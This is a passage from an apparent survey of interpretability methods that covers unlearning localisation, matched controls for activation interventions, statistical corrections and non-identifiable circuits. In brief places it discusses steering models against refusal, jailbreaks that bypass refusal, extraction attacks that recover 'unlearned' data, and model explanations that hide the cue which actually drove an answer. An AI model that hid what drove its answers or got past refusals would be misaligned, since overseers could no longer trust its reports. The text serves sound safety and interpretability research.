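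In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that locating a mechanism helps with editing if researchers locate the right one. They agree with Hase and colleagues that methods based on a component's effect on the output, including causal tracing, are poor guides to where to edit. In their experiments, edits guided by these methods often did no better than updating the whole model. They think such methods tend to pick out the parts that extract a fact and format it as an answer, and editing those parts can leave the fact available to the rest of the model.

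They instead targeted the MLP layers that retrieve facts. For a set of 1,567 athletes, they trained probes to predict each athlete's sport from the activations at different layers, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For more varied facts, they used path patching twice, first to find the components that affect the logits directly, then to find the MLPs that contribute most through those components. These MLPs are mediators that supply the fact without writing the answer themselves.

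Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only the lookup layers of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of parameters in components chosen by tracing methods or at random. They also fine-tuned every MLP, to check whether any advantage came simply from editing MLPs rather than attention heads. They tested the edits by asking about the edited facts in a multiple-choice format, and by retraining the models on half of those facts to see whether the other half returned. They report that edits to the lookup layers held up better on both tests, with fewer side effects.

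This is better evidence about location than a single successful edit, because it compares sites using the same training method and tests the knowledge in several ways. But it compares a limited set of sites, and the lookup layers could be the best of these without holding all of the knowledge. The findings can be consistent with those of Hase and colleagues, since an edit at almost any layer might change the answer to one prompt, while only some edits still work when the format changes.

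In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled tests of the assumption that identifying and modifying particular parameters can effectively remove unwanted knowledge, and concluded that it does not hold. The reason may be that attribution methods are poor at finding the right parameters, or that the knowledge has no compact location. These explanations are hard to separate in an ordinary model because nobody knows where training put the knowledge.

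Some parameters do seem to matter for specific knowledge. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identifies vectors in the weights of two models that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use while the model was running. Directly removing the vectors eliminated the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover.

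Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, worked around the missing record by planting knowledge in known weights. They took the personal details of 1,200 fictional people from an existing synthetic dataset and divided the people into six groups. They then trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters to memorise the details. Each group's details could update only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text could update all the weights. They then tried to make the models forget people from three groups and remember people from the other three.

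They again used AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, to score how well each unlearning method's changes picked out the weights where they had planted the targeted details. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO did best of three existing methods but scored only 0.515, even though they scored each method with whichever rule favoured it most. Yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that had access to the true locations and scored 0.915. SimNPO looked successful from the output alone, but its changes were not concentrated on the weights that held the addresses.

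They then retrained the models on other people's details and tried 200 times to extract each supposedly forgotten address. The oracle leaked the fewest addresses, and the two methods that try to locate knowledge before removing it leaked many. But SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did for phone and driver's licence numbers, and one of the other methods leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. The oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so location may not explain the whole difference between them. Boglioni and colleagues had put the details in scattered weights themselves, and they acknowledge that models trained in the usual way may not confine a memory to a small set of weights.

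## Which controls separate a targeted effect from general disturbance?

Treating a large logit shift as evidence that a site controls a behaviour assumes that the shift comes from the specific thing the intervention changed. Almost any large disturbance inside a language model will move a logit difference, so researchers test this assumption with matched controls. These are interventions of the same size and kind at another site or in another direction, and each tests a different alternative explanation for the shift.

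| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Random direction of equal norm (length) | Any push of this size moves the score |
| Random heads from the same layers | Any heads at this depth matter as much |
| Replacement of the right size but with no content | Losing the old activation matters, whatever replaces it |
| Direction fitted to shuffled labels | The fitting procedure yields an effective direction even from wrong labels |
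| Intervention with the same entropy or KL change | The model's predictions have become flatter or generally different |
| Unrelated behaviours and capabilities | The intervention damages everything |
| Placebo fine-tune | Any training of this kind changes the behaviour |
| Several strengths, in both directions | The shift is a side effect of a very large edit |
| Held-out prompts | The effect is peculiar to the prompts used to find it |

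### Replacing a state with noise

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked how Pythia models performed on the indirect object task during training. Early in training, the models prefer the repeated name. In the 160-million-parameter model, the mean logit difference (correct name minus repeated name) was −0.753 after 2,000 training steps and +3.790 at the end of training.

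The experiment used two replacements for the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name, in layers 3 to 5. One was the activation from a matched prompt with a third name in that position, and the other was random Gaussian noise scaled to the length of the original activation.

| Replacement | ΔB after 2,000 steps | ΔB at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the matched prompt | +0.953 | −4.123 |
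| Gaussian noise | +0.920 | −4.126 |

The noise contains no name, yet it had almost the same effect as the matched activation. The shifts therefore come from removing the original activation, not from adding the third name. Without this control, a researcher might have concluded that the third name caused them.

Dahiya and Blondin also inserted noise at other positions. At the end of training, noise at a control position, the token just after the first mention of the repeated name, lowered the score by 4.450, more than noise at the target position did. So the size of the shift doesn't single out the second mention, but the change of sign over training does, because it occurred at none of the other positions tested. The control position may also not be neutral, because in GPT-2 Small the Previous Token heads write information about the repeated name at this token, and Pythia may do something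 similar.

Content did matter in a more selective experiment. Dahiya and Blondin selected heads that favoured the repeated name, then replaced only the values these heads read at its first mention with those the other name would have produced there. The heads' output moved towards the other name. In the 160-million-parameter model, the change raised the correct name's lead over the stronger of two rivals (the repeated name and an unrelated one) by 0.972.

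Researchers can apply the same control to text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* added a sentence to an agent's reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. The agent switched to that move in every case where its eventual choice had a probability below 0.7 at that point, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases overall, so the added length explains little of the effect.

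### Random directions, random heads and shuffled labels

In the agent study, targeted and random steering both had a 3.6% success rate, where success meant switching to one intended move out of four. Skipping a single attention or MLP block changed the move in up to 29.2% of cases, but this disruption was not aimed at a particular move. A researcher who counted every change as a success would have rated the disruption far above the steering.

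Replacing the whole activation over the last 12 reasoning tokens with the activation from another decision changed the move in 25.0% of cases. In 20.8% of all cases, it changed to the other decision's move, compared with about 8.3% if the changes had been spread evenly over the three alternatives. This activation therefore seems to carry information about the move, although the figures come from the best of several layers.

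*How Far Can You Steer?* reports a clearer success for targeted steering. It measured the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, counting only the two answers on offer. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and steering strength, steering moved this probability in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144). For each combination, the study also tested 20 random directions of equal norm and 20 shuffled-label directions, each recalculated after swapping the two answers in each training example with probability one half. The average gain was close to zero for both controls.

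However, an average near zero is a weak test, because a random direction and its opposite are equally likely and their effects tend to cancel. If half of the random directions raised the score by 0.12 and half lowered it by 0.12, the average would be zero, although each moved the score as much as the real vector. A better test is whether the real vector's effect lies beyond most of the individual control effects. The study also makes this comparison, using the 97.5th percentile of the controls, but with only 20 directions that percentile depends almost entirely on the two largest values.

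When the target is a set of heads, the comparison should use other heads from the same layers, because late heads tend to have larger direct effects than early ones. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, matched components by layer and kind. In a preliminary experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of a cue's effect on the model's answer, 2.85 times as much as matched random sets (about 32%). With a score that covered the full sequence, the ratio fell to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the effect. The random heads also need an edit that suits them, as Wang and Veitch's optimised edits showed.

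Eftekharizadeh's main experiment tested whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. A sentence before each multiple-choice question said that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Each model then explained its choice. Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction representing which option the sentence named, erased it from the residual stream at the last token before the answer, and measured the change in next-token probabilities at the start of the explanation. A score of 1 means the edit had as much effect as changing the sentence to name another option.

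In Llama-3.2-3B, the score was 0.0028, meaning the edit had about 0.28% of the effect of changing the sentence. This was still more than the effect of random directions drawn to match the natural spread of the activations. But when Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction in the same way using scrambled option labels, it produced 61–76% of the edit's effect. A researcher who had used only the random directions as a control would have concluded that the edit's effect was specific.

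The scrambled direction may still carry content, though. It combines differences between activations for different named options, so it probably lies mostly in the part of the residual stream where the options differ. The result shows that most of the effect did not depend on correct labels, but the effect could still be related to the expert's sentence.

### Why equal norm does not mean equal edit size

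When a researcher adds a vector to an activation, the size of the edit is the vector's norm. When she erases a direction v of length 1 from an activation h, the size of the edit is instead |h · v|, the length of h's component along v. For example, if h = (6, 1), erasing the direction (1, 0) removes 6, while erasing (0, 1) removes only 1. In a residual stream with 2,500 dimensions, an activation of length 100 typically has a component of only about 2 along a random direction, so erasing that direction changes the activation very little.

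Replacing a whole activation raises a similar problem. Suppose the original and its replacement both have length 10. If the replacement comes from a similar prompt and has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the original, the two are about 4.5 apart. Random noise of the same length will be about 14.1 from the original. Dahiya and Blondin's noise had the same length as the original activation, but it was probably a larger edit than the matched activation.

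Eftekharizadeh measured the size of the edit each intervention made. For erasure in Llama-3.2-3B, the median ratio of the scrambled direction's edit to the target's was between 0.83 and 1.04, so a larger edit does not explain why the scrambled direction did so well. The random directions removed about 1.9 times as much as the target but had less effect, which makes the target's advantage over them more convincing.

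One result in a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed all of Eftekharizadeh's tests of specificity, with a score of 0.00047. This intervention replaced the component along the fitted direction with its value from a prompt that named another option, rather than erasing it. But the edits along the fitted direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random directions. This imbalance is expected because the fitted direction points along the difference between the two options' activations, so replacing the component along it makes a larger edit than doing the same along most other directions. Eftekharizadeh reported the imbalance with the pass and did not rescale the edits after seeing the result. A fairer comparison would set the sizes of the target and control edits in advance.

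### Matching and measuring the wider disturbance

Even edits of equal size can disturb a model unequally, because later parts respond more strongly to some directions than to others. One solution is to match the change in the model's predictions instead. A common measure is the KL divergence,

KL = Σᵢ p(i) log(p(i)/p′(i))

where p and p′ are the next-token probabilities before and after the intervention. *How Far Can You Steer?* used 48 prompts about behaviours other than the target. It rescaled random directions until their KL divergence on these prompts was within 10% of the steering vector's, which worked in 94.7% of attempts. The steering vectors still moved the target behaviour much more than these controls did.

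An intervention can also flatten a model's predictions, which raises their entropy, −Σᵢ p(i) log p(i). Some scores rise for this reason alone. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) try to make Hindi or Spanish the default language of Llama-3 8B. Their score is the total probability of tokens in the target language minus that of English tokens, over the first three generated tokens. If English tokens start with a total probability of 0.80 and Hindi tokens with 0.05, the score is −0.75. An intervention that flattens these to 0.40 and 0.10 raises the score to −0.30, although English is still four times as likely as Hindi. A control intervention that raises entropy by the same amount without targeting Hindi shows how much of a rise to expect from flattening alone.

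Dividing every logit by 2 halves the logit difference B but leaves the order of the tokens unchanged, so a fall in B from 3.5 to 1.75 could come entirely from a flatter output distribution.

Researchers can also check for damage by measuring unrelated abilities. *How Far Can You Steer?* chose steering strengths that kept the drop in scores on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning within a set limit, then tested them on new questions. On those questions, only 9 of 24 interventions met a limit of 1 percentage point and still changed the behaviour, compared with 40 of 55 for a limit of 3 points. These 55 could still damage abilities that the limit did not cover. Across the 55, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by an average of 6.63%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. The maths test had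 only 64 questions, so most of the individual falls were within the margin of error.

Testing several strengths helps to separate a targeted push from damage, especially if the researcher also reverses the direction. A targeted effect should reverse too, whereas damage often changes the score in the same direction either way. If α is the strength, she can split the shift into two parts:

- Directed part: [ΔB(α) − ΔB(−α)] / 2
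- Undirected part: [ΔB(α) + ΔB(−α)] / 2

In free text, the mean refusal score in *How Far Can You Steer?* was 2.62 without steering, 2.51 when steering towards refusal and 2.25 when steering against it. The directed part is 0.13 and the undirected part is −0.24, so most of the change was a fall in refusal that occurred with steering in either direction. This split is approximate because the study chose the strength separately for each direction, and an undirected part can also arise when a score nears the end of its scale. Testing the vector at its natural size, as in the function-vector experiments, checks whether the effect requires an unnaturally large edit.

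### A placebo for weight changes

Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so a random direction is a poor control for it. A better control is a placebo fine-tune, which uses the same training procedure on data that lacks the supposed cause.

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 500-million-parameter Qwen model on incorrect medical advice. They trained a placebo model on correct advice with the same settings. The behaviour score was the share of 93 prompts about medical emergencies on which the model recommended urgent care. The original model scored 29.0%.

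Training on incorrect advice lowered the rate by 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95% interval). For the placebo, which was training on correct advice, the interval ran from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 18.3. General effects of training on medical text are therefore unlikely to explain the fall. But the placebo is not entirely neutral, because correct advice may also teach a model to recommend urgent care.

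They then copied the original model's activations into the third-to-last layer of the fine-tuned model while it wrote its answers. The urgent-care rate rose by 11.8 points, with an interval from 2.2 to 20.4. The same patch did not significantly raise the rate in the placebo model, nor did patching an early layer of the fine-tuned model.

The early layer is a weak control for location. Nearly all of the fine-tuned layers still process the text after a patch there, but only two do after a patch at the third-to-last layer. Any late layer might therefore have given a similar result. Patching neighbouring layers, or only part of the activation, would better test whether the effect is specific to this layer.

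### Uncertainty and searching for the best site

A control is most informative when the researcher applies it to the same prompts as the target intervention. She can then calculate a difference for each prompt:

D(x) = ΔB_target(x) − ΔB_control(x)

Suppose the target's and control's shifts each have a standard deviation of 2 across the same 100 prompts, with a correlation of 0.9. The standard error of the mean difference is about 0.09. It would be about 0.28 if the two interventions were tested on separate sets of 100 prompts. Even if the target's shift is statistically significant and the control's is not, the two may be too close to tell apart, so the researcher should report an interval for the difference.

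Treating prompts built from the same sentence template as independent usually makes intervals too narrow, so Dahiya and Blondin resampled the templates first and then the prompts within each template. They replaced the outputs of the heads that favoured the repeated name with averages from prompts with no repeated name. This improved the logit difference in all four early models they tested, with every interval above zero. On the stricter score, which also included an unrelated name, only two of the four intervals were above zero.

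Searching many sites for the largest effect can also produce false positives. Suppose a researcher tests all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, none of them has any effect, and each measured shift has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.1. About seven heads will look significant at the 5% level, and the largest positive shift will be about 0.26 on average. An ordinary confidence interval around that shift doesn't account for its having been selected as the largest of 144. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of heads tested, so a shift would have to be about 3.6 standard errors from zero, instead of 2, to count as significant.

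Another remedy is to choose the site on some prompts and measure its effect on others. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the mean gain was 0.125 on the prompts used for selection and 0.124 on new ones, so selection barely inflated it. Eftekharizadeh got a less stable result, even without choosing the site for a large effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the fitted direction had an effect of +0.0018 on one set of prompts, with an interval above zero, and −0.0006 on the final test set, with an interval that included zero. Recording predictions in advance, as Agarwal and colleagues did for sign errors, also limits how freely researchers can search.

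Repeated checking is harder to correct for, because an ordinary 95% interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance. If a researcher checks after every 100 prompts and stops when the result looks good, her chance of a false positive rises. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes using confidence sequences. These are intervals that have at least a 95% chance of containing the true mean at every sample size simultaneously. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple version after n prompts is the observed mean plus or minus

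bₙ = √(log(2/δₙ) / 2n), with δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Here δ is the total error allowed, such as 0.05, and the δₙ add up to δ over all n. After 2,000 prompts, the margin is about 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the corresponding interval at a fixed sample size. A more complex version, which narrows when the scores vary little, gave a margin of about 0.005 in GPT-2 Small.

Asiaee tested the method on the indirect object task by restoring sets of heads in corrupted runs and measuring the fraction of the gap recovered. Restoring one set of 13 heads recovered an estimated 0.972 of the gap. The tighter version of the method needed 357 prompts to establish that recovery was at least 0.95, which the simple version could not establish within 2,000 prompts.

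The method also lets researchers focus on likely failures as they find them. They must still draw some tests from the original distribution, and they weight each result to correct for how often they chose that kind of test. When they scan K sites, Asiaee suggests allowing each site an error of δ/K.

The guarantee requires a bounded score, so Asiaee sets recoveries below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. This clipping can create an apparent effect. If a patch recovers −0.2 on half of the prompts and +0.2 on the other half, the true mean is 0, but the clipped mean is 0.1. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so even a precise estimate of recovery needs a matched control to show that the effect is specific.

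### Reading a table of results

In this invented example, a researcher thinks a direction in layer 8 records the position of the repeated name. She fitted the direction on one set of prompts and erases it on 400 others with new names and templates. B averages 3.5 before the intervention. Her off-target score is a logit difference for subject–verb agreement, which averages 4.0.

| Intervention | Edit size | Mean ΔB | Target minus control (95% interval) | Off-target shift |
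|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted direction, layer 8 | 6.0 | −2.0 | – | −0.1 |
| Random directions of equal norm, layer 8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −2.0 (−2.2 to −1.8) | 0.0 |
| Random directions with equal edit size, layer 8 | 6.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 (−1.7 to −1.3) | −0.6 |
| Direction fitted to shuffled labels, layer 8 | 5.5 | −0.6 | −1.4 (−1.6 to −1.2) | −0.2 |
| Direction fitted in the same way, layer 7 | 5.8 | −1.7 | −0.3 (−0.5 to −0.1) | −0.1 |

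Erasing the fitted direction at layer 8 removes 57% of the behaviour score but only 2.5% of the off-target score. The damage is therefore uneven across the model's abilities, but the off-target score covers only one unrelated task, so other abilities may also be damaged.

The target has its largest advantage over random directions of equal norm, but this comparison is the least informative. The random directions removed only a twentieth as much of the activation as the target did, so their failure to move B is weak evidence that the fitted direction is special.

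An edit of the same size along a random direction lowers B by 0.5, so general disturbance could account for about a quarter of the original shift. These random edits reduce both scores by about 15%, as one would expect from general damage. The targeted edit has four times the effect, mostly on the naming task. She should also check each random direction individually, in case a few do as well as the fitted one.

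A direction derived from shuffled labels reproduces 30% of the effect with an edit of nearly the same size. The other 70% depends on having the right labels, which supports the claim that the original direction carries relevant information.

The same procedure works almost as well at layer 7 as at layer 8. The difference of 0.3 is small, though it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the four comparisons, which widens its interval to about −0.55 to −0.05. The researcher has good evidence that the information in this direction affects which name the model prefers, but little evidence that layer 8 is where the model controls the choice, because the residual stream may carry the same information from layer 7 to layer 8.

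## What do logit shifts leave undetermined about the causal structure?

Careful controls can show that a shift is specific to a site, but two models with different internal wiring can respond identically to every single-site intervention. Suppose a researcher studies two parts whose activations, a₁ and a₂, are both 1 on her prompt, where the behaviour score B is 4. At least two arrangements fit:

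- *Chain*: part 2 copies part 1, so a₂ = a₁, and B = 2 + 2a₂. The rest of the model supplies the constant 2.
- *Parallel*: the prompt sets a₁ and a₂ separately, and B = 2a₁ + 2a₂.

| Intervention | ΔB in the chain | ΔB in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Set a₁ to 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Set a₂ to 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Set both to 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Set a₁ to 0 and hold a₂ at 1 | 0 | −2 |

Testing more values at one site doesn't help, because setting either activation to any value v gives B = 2 + 2v in both models. The researcher can distinguish the models by intervening on both parts at once, or by holding one fixed while changing the other, as path patching does. She could also set a₁ to 0 and record a₂, which falls to 0 in the chain model and stays at 1 in the parallel model, but this requires measuring activations as well as logits.

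Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Joshi and colleagues apply this idea to interpretability. Explanations are in the same *equivalence class* if they cannot be distinguished with the available tests. The chain and the parallel model are in the same class under single-site interventions, but one joint ablation is enough to distinguish them.

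### Causes that single-site tests miss

Ablation relies on a counterfactual definition of causation, in which a part causes the output if the output would have been different without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes cases where this definition fails, including what philosophers call *overdetermination*. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have broken it. As with the inputs to an OR, removing either throw changes nothing, so neither counts as a cause under this definition.

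If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, hers breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. This is *preemption*, and Mueller counts the Backup Name Mover heads as an example. He expects a simple ablation to find the first cause, and the backup to appear only once the first cause is gone. But an ablation finds the first cause only if the backup doesn't fully compensate for its loss. Removing the Name Mover heads barely changed the logit difference, so a researcher could easily have missed both them and their backups.

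Causal dependence is also not always transitive, meaning that A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. For example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him and survives because he ducks, but he does not survive because of the boulder. Similarly, a part of a model may strongly affect a later part that strongly affects the logits, yet ablating the first part may leave the logits unchanged. Dependence is transitive when all the information must pass through the intermediate step, such as the whole residual stream after a layer, but Mueller sees no reason to expect single heads or neurons to be such bottlenecks.

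Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M of what this can hide. An earlier study had looked for the sparse-autoencoder features that help the model continue a numbered list. It found a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no features feeding into it, because the search scored features by their effect on the output. Mueller repeated the search, scoring features by their effect on the layer-3 feature's activation instead of on a logit difference. He found layer-0 features for particular numbers, layer-1 features for lists of numbers and layer-2 features for increasing sequences. He labelled the features by inspecting them, so the labels are less certain than the connections.

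Single-site tests also miss routes that the model uses only on prompts outside the test. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracts a separate circuit for each example of a task. Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs are largely the same across examples, but they also recur across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but differ from one example to the next. An average shift over many prompts may therefore combine several routes, none of which the model uses on every prompt.

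It is less clear how common overdetermination is in language models. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large model. He noted that when an output has several causes, their effects usually add up, so an ablation can detect each one separately.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even a researcher who tests whole circuits may find several that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

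They first searched for circuits and found 85 subsets of the network that computed XOR perfectly when run alone. For each subset, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found 45,543 in total, an average of 535.8 per subset. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 placements that passed all their tests, including some for each algorithm.

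Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, probably because the network had less spare capacity for each gate.

Apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, XOR has only four distinct inputs, so getting the answers right rules out far fewer explanations than it would on natural text. A subset of the network that can compute XOR on its own also may not be the one the full network relies on. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

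Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-2 on the indirect object task in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched for a small set of connections that performs the task with all others zeroed, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of roughly 32,500. With either set, GPT-2 chose the right name on 100% of prompts. The sets shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

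Removing the first set from the full model leaves 1,193 of the second set's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%, about the level of guessing, so the two sets are not spare copies of one mechanism. Either the second set needs some of the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the rest of the model interferes with it. The search also had great freedom in choosing connections and was rewarded for finding sets whose removal breaks the task. A set that works alone may therefore be a mechanism that the search assembled from the model's parts rather than one that operates in the intact model.

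Chen and colleagues reduced the circuit to three connections that still chose the right name 86.7% of the time. They form a single path from the input to the first MLP, to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. That head is one of the two Negative Name Movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. With nothing from the prompt reaching its queries and keys, it should attend equally to every position. It would then lower the repeated name's logit about twice as much as the other's, so the right name would have the higher logit. If this explanation is correct, the small circuit solves the task by a very different method from the one Wang and colleagues traced in the full model.

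The three connections also show that single removals can be very misleading. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would have dismissed all three. Removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%.

Accuracy may exaggerate this interaction. If each removal lowered a logit difference of 3.5 by 2, the right name would stay ahead after one removal but not after two, even though the effects only added up. But a third removal should then have reduced accuracy further, and accuracy barely changed, from about 31.3% to 31.2%. The logit differences would help show how much the removals interact.

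Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured logit differences for all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the right answer is Scar. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the intermediate answer overtake the right one in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did so.

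The full group was rarely necessary, since the smallest subset that reversed the preference had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons each reversed it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer started less than 4 logits ahead, but in only 4 of the 13 where its lead was larger. The study is a small pilot, and Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the data.

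Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Suppose intervening on each of 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.4. If the lead is 2, any six neurons are enough to reverse the preference, so the group can be split into two halves that each reverse it. If the lead is 3, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. The two cases differ only in the size of the lead. Disjoint subsets that each flip an answer therefore show that there are several ways to overturn it, but they don't show that the model computes it twice.

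Evidence from the unmodified model would more strongly support parallel computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work on Llama-2 7B in which several interchangeable routes write the answer simultaneously during step-by-step reasoning.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about model internals using a three-level hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each level needs stronger evidence than the one below. Their worked example is refusal.

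| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | Someone can read refusal from this layer | Whether the model computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Edits here change refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is *the* mechanism, and whether it covers new jailbreaks |
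| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, which change would have produced a refusal? | That change would have produced a refusal on this run | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

An average ΔB belongs to the second level. If patching a set of parts changes the behaviour, Joshi and colleagues accept that the patch is sufficient to shift the output, but not that those parts are necessary or that no other set would have the same effect. Necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular prompt without those parts, so it belongs to the third level.

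Language models may seem to make the third level easy to reach because, as Asiaee points out, a network contains no randomness once the input and the intervention are fixed. A researcher can rerun the prompt on which the jailbreak worked, change one activation and read the new logits, whereas nobody can rerun a patient's illness without the drug.

The researcher must still say what stays fixed. In the chain, B would have been 2 lower without part 1 if part 2 were free to respond, but no lower if part 2 stayed at 1. Both are correct answers to different questions. People also usually ask about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. Many different changes to the activations could count as recognising harm, and rerunning the prompt does not determine which one to make.

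In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half of the claims could be read as being at a higher level than their evidence. The researchers assigned levels partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use loosely, so the study measures how readers could interpret a claim more than what its authors believed.

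### A good score and a unique explanation

Lin and Liu put the same concern in a slogan, "Validation is not identification." A validation score, such as a patch's effect or a circuit's faithfulness, measures what happened under an intervention. To conclude that a particular mechanism is responsible, a researcher also needs assumptions that exclude the alternatives. For activation patching, they list three:

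- *Circuit completeness*: the chosen parts account for every route to the behaviour.
- *Pathway exclusivity*: the patch does not switch on a dormant route.
- *Metric sufficiency*: the score captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

The two circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 both have perfect accuracy, so accuracy cannot establish that either is the correct explanation. Yavuz tested a 600-million-parameter model on questions about capital cities, each with two options, and found that setting 12 neurons to zero lowered the right option's lead by 27%. The result passed several common checks: zeroing random neurons had no effect, the 12 neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and the result held on new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activations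 were nearly the same on every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

Lin and Liu propose that papers disclose their assumptions, as economists do when they claim that a policy caused an outcome. Authors would say in the abstract whether the claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it, then list the assumptions in a numbered section. They would test each core assumption, show how the results change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it. They would also discuss how their conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

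For the indirect object circuit, the list would include the assumption that the 26 heads account for every route to the right name. Wang and colleagues' completeness test already provides evidence against this, since their greedy search found a gap of 3.09. Under the proposal, readers would see that result as a failed assumption as well as one of three scores.

The evidence that papers lack a section on identification assumptions is weaker than the headline count suggests. The larger audit found no such section in any of its 30 papers, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not tell whether the body of a paper contained one. The smaller audit of ten hand-picked papers did search the main text, but it had only one coder.

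The other counts are less stable. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between coders, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers treated a validation score as causal support without stating assumptions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that disclosures are hard to recognise, but it could equally reflect an unclear coding rule. Their case for disclosure doesn't depend on the counts, because a causal conclusion depends on its assumptions no matter how many papers state them.

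They also consider the objection that such sections would become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for real tests, not just a completed list. Authors who see their work as engineering could avoid the requirement by describing what an edit does without making causal claims about mechanisms.

### Tests that narrow the candidates

*Joint interventions* are the most direct remedy. The interaction between two parts is

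I = ΔB(both) − ΔB(part 1) − ΔB(part 2)

In the chain, I = −2 + 2 + 2 = 2, and in the parallel model I = −4 + 2 + 2 = 0. The joint ablation therefore distinguishes these two models, but a result of I = 2 does not prove that the model is a chain. Suppose the prompt sets a₁ and a₂ separately and B = 2 + 2 × min(a₁, a₂), so that B rises above 2 only when both parts are active. Setting either or both to 0 lowers B by 2, as in the chain. Setting a₁ to 0 while holding a₂ at 1 distinguishes this model from the chain, because it lowers B by 2 here but leaves B unchanged in the chain.

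Nobody can test every combination of parts in a full model, so Mueller suggests greedy searches over sets of parts. He also recommends both ablating a part where it is active and activating it on prompts where it is normally inactive. He recommends varying the prompts too, so that two causes that usually occur together sometimes occur separately.

*Interchange tests* start from a stated hypothesis. The underlying theory, *causal abstraction*, asks whether a simple algorithm and a network respond in matching ways when someone changes their internal variables. A test proceeds as follows:

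1. Write down the algorithm and its variables, and say which activations in the network hold each variable.
2. Choose a base prompt and a source prompt.
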